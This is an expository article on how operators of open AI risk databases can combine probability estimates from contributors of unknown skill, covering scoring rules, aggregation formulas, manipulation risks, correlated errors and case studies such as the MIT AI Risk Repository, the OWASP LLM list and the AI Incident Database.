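# Weighting estimates from contributors of unknown skill in open AI risk databases

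## The problem and the basic ways to combine estimates

An open risk database is a public collection of risks to which outsiders can submit entries, ratings or probability estimates. Several groups now keep lists of ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm, and policymakers, auditors and companies consult them. When the people who run such a list ask outsiders how likely each harm is, they have to combine many answers into one published figure, usually knowing very little about who is answering. A contributor is any account that submits an estimate, and its user may be a specialist, a member of the public or an automated program. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the estimates into one number or distribution.

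### What a contributor can submit

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a well-known collection. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it holds more than 1,700 risks that researchers extracted from 74 published frameworks. Each entry gives the source's title and authors, with supporting quotations and page numbers, but no probability. The repository classifies risks by cause (whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, on purpose or not, before or after release) and by subdomain, with 24 subdomains such as fraud and governance failure.

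The simplest contribution is a new risk. Anyone can suggest one to the MIT AI Risk Repository through a public feedback form, and the team reviews the suggestions for later versions (*Repository Update*, 2025). An editor can check a suggestion against its source and the existing entries without knowing how well the contributor forecasts.

A rating puts a risk on a scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise after seeing the others' answers. In this one, 272 AI experts used a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" to rate how vulnerable various groups are. Ratings are quick to give, but no later event can show that a 4 was right and a 3 wrong, and two people may mean different things by a 4.

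A probability refers to a defined event and a deadline, so people can check it against what happened once the deadline passes. For severity, Saeri and colleagues had each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This method showed differences that an average score hides. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics between developers had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics.

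### Scoring a probability

The usual check is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a contributor gives a 10 percent chance that criminals will use a certain AI model in a reported ransomware attack this year. If no such attack comes to light, the score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If one does, it is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.)

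The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. A contributor who believes 10 percent and reports it expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, where lower is better. Reporting 30 percent raises the expected score to 0.13, and reporting zero raises it to 0.10. Some rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting theory and practice, gives the example of the linear score, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, where higher is better, the same contributor expects 0.82 from an honest answer and 0.90 from answering zero. The linear score would therefore be a bad choice for a list of unlikely disasters, because it would encourage contributors to report zero.

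Averaged over many questions, the score reflects two different qualities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of the events someone calls 30 percent likely, about 30 percent should occur. Informativeness, which statisticians call resolution, is how well the forecasts separate the events that occur from those that do not. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the standard way to split the average score. Group the N forecasts by the probability stated, so that group k has nₖ forecasts of qₖ, of which a share fₖ came true, and let f be the share that came true overall. Then:

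average Brier score = f(1 − f) − Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + Σ(nₖ/N)(qₖ − fₖ)²

The first term is the difficulty of the questions, which no forecaster can change. The middle term rewards informative forecasts, and the last penalises poor calibration.

Suppose contributors estimate the probabilities of 100 events, 10 of which happen. A contributor who answers 10 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, but these estimates don't help anyone decide which risks to worry about. Another contributor answers 40 percent for 20 events, of which 8 happen, and 2.5 percent for the other 80, of which 2 happen. This contributor is just as well calibrated, so the better score of 0.0675 comes entirely from more informative estimates.

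### Why track records are missing

A track record is a contributor's scored history of forecasts on questions that have since been settled. Where good records exist, the operators can use performance weighting, which bases each contributor's share of the combined estimate on their measured accuracy. Otherwise, the natural fallback is equal weighting, which gives everyone the same share.

An open database will mostly lack track records for its contributors. A new account has no history, and where accounts are anonymous, someone with a bad history can abandon the account and open another.

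Many of the risks also settle too late to score contributors' estimates, or never settle. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes threats to humanity's survival as a domain "with slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". For questions that can never be scored against an outcome, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking forecasters to predict one another's forecasts instead. Other fields have the same difficulty. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 53 studies that combined expert predictions and found that only 22 had measured performance with a formal metric, mostly because there was no true answer to compare with, as with one study's question about changes in rainfall over the next million years.

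Luck can also hide a difference in skill when people answer few questions, and MacKay works out for how long. In the example, events are truly 50 percent likely, one forecaster is always ten points off, and a rival knows the true probabilities. The weaker forecaster loses 0.01 per question on average, while chance moves the gap on a single question by about 0.1. Over N questions, the effect of chance on the average gap shrinks to 0.1/√N. After 100 questions it is as large as the difference in skill, and the weaker forecaster still comes out ahead about 16 percent of the time. After 400 questions that falls to about 2 percent.

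Skill is harder to measure on rare events. By the same formula, telling a contributor who says 2 percent from one who correctly says 1 percent takes roughly 400 questions to reach the 16 percent mark and 1,600 to reach the 2 percent mark. Practical experience is more consistent with the lower of these figures. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting experiment, puts the requirement at around 100 questions and reports that the project needed nine months to identify its good forecasters. Few visitors to a risk database will answer 100 questions that resolve within a year.

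Recruiting specialists does not solve the problem of unknown skill. Saeri and colleagues write that their experts are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that the published probabilities summarise belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. That is a fair reason, but the accuracy of the probabilities is still unknown.

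### Five rules and one example

Suppose ten contributors give honest estimates of the chance that some AI-related harm will occur within five years. From lowest to highest, their estimates are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 30 percent. The table shows the results of the common rules for combining estimates, where p₁ to pₙ are the individual estimates.

| Aggregation rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
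| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 8.1% |
| Weighted mean | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights of zero or more that add to 1 | depends on the weights |
| Median | the middle estimate in order of size, or the mean of the middle two | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | drop the k lowest and k highest, then take the mean of the rest | 6.25% (k = 1) |
| Geometric mean of odds | oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ); O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n); result = O/(1 + O) | about 5.2% |

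The ten estimates add up to 81, so the arithmetic mean is 8.1 percent, and the one estimate of 30 percent contributes 3 of those points. Dropping the 1 and the 30 leaves eight estimates that add up to 50, so the trimmed mean is 6.25 percent. The fifth and sixth estimates are both 5, so the median is 5 percent, and it would stay there if the highest estimate were 20 or 60. The geometric mean uses odds instead of probabilities, so 1 percent becomes 1 to 99 and 30 percent becomes 3 to 7. The tenth root of the product of all ten odds is about 0.055, or 1 to 18, which converts back to 5.2 percent. With equal weights, the weighted mean equals the arithmetic mean. If the person who said 30 percent gets half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the weighted mean rises to 17.8 percent.

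So the same ten honest answers yield anything from 5 to 8.1 percent before anyone has asked whom to trust.

Because the Brier score is a squared distance, the arithmetic mean of a group's forecasts always scores at least as well as the group's members do on average. In the example, the mean's advantage is 0.007, the variance of the ten estimates, whether or not the harm occurs. A good forecaster in the group may still beat the mean.

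The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds a consistency argument for averaging probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts assigns 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives every event one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5 percent, which adds up to 97.5 percent. This matters when contributors spread 100 points over severity levels, as the experts in the Delphi study did, because the arithmetic means still add up to 100, while medians and geometric means may need rescaling.

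The case for the geometric mean of odds rests on how it handles very small probabilities. If one person says 10 percent and another says 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent, and it stays at about 5 percent if the second person says one in a trillion. Any special knowledge behind the smaller number is lost. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 1 percent to about one in three million. The essay replies that this sensitivity is dangerous when the source is bad. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one estimate among many can move their arithmetic mean only a little, but odds have no upper limit and can be arbitrarily close to zero, so one extreme estimate can move their geometric mean much further. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other answers are, unless the operators limit the range of answers they accept.

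Readers of the essay replied that the question is empirical. One of them simulated experts who follow the same evidence but stop at different times, and found that averaging log odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds) did better than averaging probabilities. The same reader noted that medians and log-odds averages had consistently beaten averages of probabilities on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a public forecasting site. This is decent evidence for a crowd that is trying to be right and gets feedback when questions close, but an open risk database can't count on either condition.

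All five rules in the table can also give the wrong answer when experts have different evidence. If two experts start from 50 percent and each finds separate evidence that counts three to one against the event, each reports 25 percent. All five rules then return 25 percent, but the combined evidence gives odds of nine to one against, or 10 percent. The operators would need to know where the estimates came from to work this out. McAndrew and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on the best rule, and report that elaborate methods have only marginally improved on equal weighting.

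### Skill and motive

Operators who do not know their contributors cannot tell how accurate each one can be, or whether each one wants the published number to be accurate. Honest contributors with little skill make mistakes that partly cancel out, as long as they do not all make the same mistake. A manipulator is a contributor who submits estimates or trades to move the published number rather than to make it more accurate. Manipulators err in a direction they choose, and they may know the subject very well. For example, a firm that sells the product in question would gain from a low figure, while a campaign group would gain from a high one.

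Unknown skill and bad motives need different remedies. To judge skill without waiting for track records, organisers can ask calibration questions (also called seed questions), whose true answers they know or will soon learn, or compute a peer score, which estimates how accurate a contributor is likely to be using only other contributors' answers. To limit the effect of bad motives, they can choose a rule with a high breakdown point, the share of bad estimates a rule can tolerate before those estimates can move its output arbitrarily far. They can also guard against a Sybil attack, in which one person or group controls many accounts that the system treats as separate contributors.

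Giving more weight to contributors who lead a ranking can help with unknown skill but make the problem of motive worse. Suppose the operators rank contributors by how much better they score than everyone else on the same questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a user can climb such a ranking by opening puppet accounts and having them forecast badly. Say that ten people answer a set of questions and each has an average Brier score of 0.20. One of them adds ten puppets that score a much worse 0.80. The average of the other accounts rises to about 0.52, so the puppets' owner, a mediocre forecaster, appears to beat them by 0.32. The nine honest rivals get nearly the same lift, so the trick works best on questions that few other people answer, and a database with 1,700 entries has many of those. Equal weighting would give the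 owner only the puppets' own small shares of the weight, but this ranking also raises the weight of the owner's real account, which can then shift the estimate for any risk the owner cares about.

Sempere and Lawsen derive this from the scoring rule and do not report anyone doing it. They do have evidence of a milder effect on honest users. One forecaster in Metaculus's top ten reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share".

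## What existing AI risk collections do with contributors' estimates

The people who run existing collections have mostly avoided combining estimates from strangers. They publish a combined probability only where they limit who can contribute. The MIT Delphi study comes closest to an exception, because people could nominate themselves for its panel.

### An open list with one curator

In 2020 Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, published a spreadsheet of estimates of existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly extreme and lasting disaster. People were still citing an informal 2008 survey of researchers because they knew of few other estimates, and Aird hoped that a wider range of estimates would make readers less dependent on any one source.

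Anyone can suggest an estimate or a correction in a comment. Aird checks the comments and copies the relevant ones into the spreadsheet. Comparing a suggestion with its source can catch an invented or misquoted estimate, but it does not show whether the estimate is any good. The spreadsheet lists quick guesses and the results of long studies without weighting them. Updates also depend on one person's time, and the last one listed on the front sheet was on 1 May 2023.

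Averaging the entries would be a mistake. Aird warns that estimates in the same category often have different deadlines or refer to different outcomes, and that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. Suppose one researcher estimates 10 percent, four others adopt that figure, and five more independently estimate 1 percent each. The mean of the ten entries is 5.5 percent, but the mean of the six independent judgements is 2.5 percent. *Databases of existential risk estimates*, a guide from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, advises against combining the estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact. It also points to a separate spreadsheet that Aird made to help people make their own estimates.

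The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a prominent researcher's guess can spread through a community until it looks like a consensus. The wording of a question can matter even more. Titotal cites a 2023 survey in which the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2 percent. When the surveyors gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million. This 600,000-fold difference is far larger than any difference between aggregation rules.

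Slides that appear to be Aird's, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, list "Giving lower-quality sources equal weight" as a common problem. They propose "Give weights?" as a remedy but include no formula. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, assessed the method and evidence behind each estimate. They found that researchers often cite poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist, and recommended wider use of Delphi studies and other structured ways of questioning experts.

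### Screened panels with equal shares

The MIT study is the kind of exercise they recommend. Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, outreach through professional networks, and a public self-nomination form. They approached 826 people by invitation or nomination, of whom 163 completed the survey. The other 109 or so panel members, or 40 percent, presumably came through the public form or professional outreach.

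To qualify, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The survey began with screening questions to enforce this rule. The paper describes no other check on people who arrived through the public form, so a determined impostor could probably have passed.

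Participants then said which of the 24 risks they knew about and estimated severity only for those, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. This keeps people from guessing about unfamiliar subjects, but it may also raise the estimates, because people often specialise in a risk that worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. They also asked every participant to name three top concerns from the full list. The two rankings partly differ. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the whole panel's concerns but only 20th in severity.

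The study's three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the published figures are means with equal weighting. If organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel's mean estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years include:

| Risk | Mean estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
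| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The researchers calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random panels from the real one and measuring how much the mean varies. The intervals therefore reflect chance in who took part, but not any tendency of the whole panel to overstate the risks. The panel may have had such a tendency, since its members were not forecasters with track records and, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best general forecasters do. The researchers describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard that 20 percent and 3 percent would meet.

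The definition of catastrophe adds more uncertainty because it covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths to the loss of privacy, and different experts may have had different ones in mind. On the severity scale, severe financial losses also stop at $10 billion while catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10 percent threshold in their headline finding.

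A dishonest participant could do the same where few people rated a risk. If 34 people rate a risk and their mean is 8 percent, one more account that puts all 100 points on catastrophe raises the mean to 10.6 percent. With 163 raters, it would raise the mean only to 8.6 percent. The paper says that anonymous collection and reporting in aggregate limit the influence of participants' commercial or political interests. Anonymity may relieve people of pressure from employers or colleagues, but it does not reduce a biased answer's share of the mean. The team has also published the data, which is a better safeguard because others can test how far the results depend on a few extreme answers.

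Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a much smaller panel and asked more of each member. To study how much AI adds to the expected damage from cyberattacks, they modeled nine types of attack. They used human experts to estimate AI's effect in one of them, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record in the field or had joined similar studies, and nine accepted.

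The panel followed a version of the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert works alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They also write down their reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their estimates and reasons. In this study they met in an online workshop, with highly accurate forecasters as facilitators.
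3. **Estimate.** Each expert again works alone and gives a final set of numbers.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final estimates.

The confidence figure makes the ranges comparable. One expert might be 90 percent sure that an attack succeeds between 10 and 40 percent of the time, while another gives the same range with 60 percent confidence. Without the confidence figures, the two estimates would look identical.

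To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's numbers and ran a simulation. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value from that expert's distribution for every part of the model, and calculated the total damage. Using one expert per run preserves the links between that expert's beliefs, for example when someone who expects more attackers also expects them to succeed more often. Every expert had the same chance of selection and therefore equal weight, supplying about 11 percent of the runs. Organisers can add performance weights to the protocol, but this team did not.

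Even small panels of invited specialists produce odd answers. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack than about probabilities, possibly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. A few high estimates of these quantities can dominate a mean. If eight experts expect a loss of $1 million and one expects $100 million, the mean is $12 million and the median is $1 million. An open database that asks for losses in dollars would therefore be easier to distort than one that asks for probabilities.

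The protocol is also slow. The ransomware model needed up to 50 sets of estimates per expert per round, and the team says the process takes weeks or months. For the other models, they instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI system, to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, the AI's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, so an open database should not treat five accounts that use the same AI system as five independent opinions.

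Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published them so that experts could see precisely where they disagree.

### A vote blended with incident data

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a widely used list of the ten most important risks in applications built on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. For the 2026 edition, about 29 practitioners scored the importance of each candidate risk. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes how the working group combined these scores with a record of real incidents. Lambros and Wilson both lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP publication. It does not describe how the group screened the practitioners.

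The method weights the vote at 0.75 and the incident data at 0.25. To make the two comparable, it first converts each into the number of standard deviations a risk lies above or below the average. A risk that is one standard deviation above average in the vote and one below in the data gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, so it still ranks above average. For three risks, the data were too weak to estimate how many incidents the method missed, so their positions depend on the vote alone.

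Lambros and Wilson give two reasons for this split. The list is meant to express the consensus of practitioners, so the vote should count for more. The incident data are useful but patchy, because they include only incidents that reach public databases and miss some kinds more than others. With a quarter of the weight, the data can move a risk noticeably when the two sources are far apart, but one imperfect dataset can't overturn the vote. These reasons are sensible, but the weights are a judgement and were not derived from the past accuracy of either source.

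The two sources agree only weakly. Their Cohen's kappa is about 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 90 percent interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance.

The vote measures importance and the incident data measure frequency, so neither can be used to check the other's accuracy, even where they disagree most. Voters ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads) first, but it came 12th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers already defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and reach the public record. Voters ranked the poisoning of an AI system's long-term memory fourth, but it came 16th in the data, perhaps because the threat is too new to have caused many recorded incidents. Misinformation came second in the data and 13th in the vote. Many of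 those incidents involve deepfakes, which practitioners may not regard as a weakness in a language model.

The incident ranking has its own errors. Three AI models sorted 6,639 incidents into categories, and in a human check their labels were right between 13 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the category. The analysis corrects for these errors, but one person made all the judgements in its main answer key. Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because the result did not change when four AI models, including the three that did the original sorting, sorted a test set of incidents again. This test covers only the sorting of incidents and does not measure the accuracy of the 29 voters, which remains unknown.

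### Open suggestions and recruited voters

An earlier project let members of the public add risks as well as rank them. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited 1,000 Americans whose age, sex, income and region matched the national population. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results. According to the organisation's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time about making AI safe and chose the one they preferred, and they could also write statements for others to judge. Researchers call this format a wiki survey.

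The organisers wrote 92 statements, and participants added 44 that passed moderation. Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranking statements. The top one expressed concern about people relying on AI they do not understand. This is good evidence that open suggestions can improve a list, since the organisers had tried to cover the field and still missed the wording people liked most.

Moderators followed rules they had set beforehand. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and any statement the organisers felt unable to act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Some participants may have held that view strongly, but the final ranking could not show it. Moderation rules can therefore affect a result as much as vote-counting rules.

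The survey ranked statements by their ratio of wins to losses, so a participant who judged more pairs had more influence unless the organisers limited the number. Recruiting the participants gave some protection against organised voting, which an open website would lose. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the voting platform, mentions that OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. Accuracy was not a problem for the survey because it asked what people wanted, not what would happen.

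### Checking reports instead of people

The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, accepts reports from anyone without knowing their skill, and human editors review them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules in force since October 2026. An editor checks that the report describes a specific event, that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and that someone was harmed or nearly harmed. For example, an editor would accept a report of a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who had cloned a relative's voice. A chatbot's wrong answer would usually not qualify if nobody relied on it.

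The editor also searches for existing records of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new report to it as further evidence instead of counting another incident. This prevents heavy news coverage, or a campaign of repeated submissions, from inflating the count. In 2024 the database held more than 3,000 reports on just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

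The editors record public allegations in cautious wording and do not decide whether every claim is true. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a smaller list of failures by AI agents, requires a source that the company's staff can open and that contains a sentence confirming what happened. It sets aside submissions that staff cannot verify and leaves them out of its totals.

These checks work because a report describes something outside the contributor's own judgment. A probability has no source document, so an editor can reject an estimate for an unclear question or a missing explanation but cannot confirm that 5 percent is right.

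Even the severity of past events is hard to agree on. In a small test in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents and followed the same instructions to rate each incident for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Contributors who rate the severity of future harms have less evidence to work from than these reviewers did.

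### Workable methods, unknown accuracy

| Collection | Who can contribute | How the operators combine answers | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aird's database | Anyone, by comment | They do not | One curator |
| MIT Delphi study | Qualified volunteers and invited experts | Mean, equal weighting | Screening questions |
| Cyber risk model | Nine invited experts | Simulation, equal weighting | Selection and discussion |
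| OWASP list | About 29 practitioners | Vote 0.75, incident data 0.25 | A second source of evidence |
| 2023 wiki survey | 1,000 recruited Americans | Wins and losses in paired choices | Recruitment and moderation |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with a source | They do not combine estimates | Human editors |

All of these methods are workable: people took part, and the operators published something useful. A public nomination form can help fill an expert panel, and a few editors can manage suggestions from strangers. However, none of the operators tested contributors' accuracy to set their weights, so their experience cannot show whether equal weighting gave better estimates than another rule would have.

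The MIT forecasts will be easier to judge after their five-year period ends in September 2030. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5 percent. If those figures are well calibrated, the expected number of risks that lead to a catastrophe is at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1. A period with no catastrophes would be evidence against the panel's calibration, but not conclusive evidence. Because the risks are linked, even a calibrated forecast could be consistent with no catastrophes in most possible futures and many in a few. The estimates also assume that governments and companies add no new safeguards. If they do add some, those safeguards could be the reason no catastrophe occurred.

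## What theory proves about weighting strangers

If contributors are honest and the operators know how accurate each one is, a short calculation gives the best weights. The results get weaker when the operators don't know each contributor's accuracy, weaker still when they also don't know where the estimates came from, and weakest when they don't know who is honest either.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

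Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus an error, and the errors are independent with mean zero. If contributor i's error has variance σᵢ² and the weights wᵢ sum to 1, the error of the weighted mean has variance w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ².

Moving a little weight from contributor j to contributor i changes this sum in proportion to wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ². At the best weights no such move helps, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for everyone. Since the weights add to 1:

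wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²)

For example, if one contributor typically misses by 5 percentage points and another by 10, their variances are 25 and 100, so the best weights are 80 and 20 percent. The combined estimate then typically misses by 4.5 points. With equal weighting it would miss by 5.6 points, which is worse than using the better contributor alone.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Their full formula also uses the correlations between contributors' errors. The review reports that, in practice, forecasters did better when they ignored the correlations and weighted each source by its past squared errors, because they could not estimate the correlations well.

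### Why estimated weights often lose

Operators have to estimate the variances from a limited record, and mistakes in the weights add error to the combined estimate. As a result, elaborate weights often fail to beat a simple average, though in theory they should. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

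Suppose two contributors are equally accurate, with normally distributed errors, but the operators don't know this and set weights from the contributors' squared errors on m test questions. These weights raise the expected squared error of the combined estimate by a fraction 1/(m + 1) compared with equal weighting, or 17 percent after five questions and 5 percent after 20. Now suppose one contributor's typical error is 20 percent larger than the other's. Perfect weights would reduce the squared error by only about 3 percent, and estimated weights need about 28 questions before they beat equal ones. Operators would need more questions for yes-or-no events, because they see only whether the event happened, not how far each probability was from the right one.

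Researchers disagree about how much of the puzzle this explains. In the standard account, estimated weights often end up further from the best weights than equal weights are. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) argues that this account is incomplete. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) emphasizes that tests can easily miss large differences between two sets of weights because of chance variation in the underlying forecasts. On either account, operators with short records should not expect a visible gain from finely tuned weights.

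*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which equal weights are exactly right. The sum of a contributor's error variance and the covariances of their error with everyone else's must be the same for every contributor. Real contributors will not meet this condition exactly, but operators who have no information that distinguishes one new account from another have no reason to expect different sums, so equal weighting is their best starting point.

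Between equal and estimated weights lies a compromise called shrinkage:

new weight = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

The operators can blend the two kinds of weights, giving a share λ to equal weights and 1 − λ to estimated weights. If skill differs, equal weights are wrong by a fixed amount, while estimated weights are right on average but vary by chance. Suppose a contributor's equal weight is off by 0.1 from the best weight, and the estimated weight is typically off by 0.2. The best λ is then 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8, and the blended weight is typically off by 0.09, less than either alone.

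*A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) credits Clemen and Winkler with a 1986 version of this idea, which pulls the weights toward equality but still lets the data move them away from it. Feng and colleagues calculated λ from the data and tested their method on forecasts of US stock returns from 13 predictors. One month ahead, the blend beat both equal and fully estimated weights. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the estimated weights did best, so heavy shrinkage is not always right.

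An open database could give each new account equal weight, then adjust that weight as the account answers questions with known answers. Tests on archived expert studies, described later, show how much performance weighting helps in practice.

### When contributors share their errors

So far the errors have been independent. If they are equally large and each pair has correlation r, the average of n estimates has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is the variance one would get from this many independent contributors:

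n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 10 contributors | 100 contributors | 1,000 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When contributors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 100 contributors provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that above two. In general, for a correlation of r, the limit is 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) proved results of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the limits as remarkably low.

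Ordinary behaviour, such as reading the same news report and adding some knowledge of one's own, can produce a correlation of 0.5 between people's errors. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) considers forecasters who each combine a shared source with an equally noisy private one. If everyone gives the shared source half of the weight, their errors correlate at 0.5, and 100 forecasters count as about two independent ones. If they give it a quarter, the correlation falls to 0.1, and 100 forecasters count as about nine independent ones.

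Professional forecasters have this problem too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the combined COVID-19 forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published. Its error was 34 percent below that of a simple baseline, compared with 33 percent below for the best single model. One cluster of 14 models had an average correlation of 0.86, so by the formula they counted as little more than one independent model.

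Many contributors to an AI risk database will presumably ask an AI model for help, and people who ask the same model will share its errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared error in 2.5 million rough estimates of quantities from 15 freely downloadable models. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so 30 answers were as informative as 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and 30 answers were as informative as about 1.65 independent ones.

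Changing the aggregation rule does not remove an error that all the estimates share. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all too high by that amount. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of models debate for three rounds, the spread within a team shrank by 93 percent but the shared error hardly changed, so greater agreement did not indicate greater accuracy.

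These were fairly small models, and they were not asked for probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three larger but now dated models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because Spiro measured errors against the outcomes. If three forecasters independently arrive at 30 percent and the event happens, they all miss by 70 percentage points.

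More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

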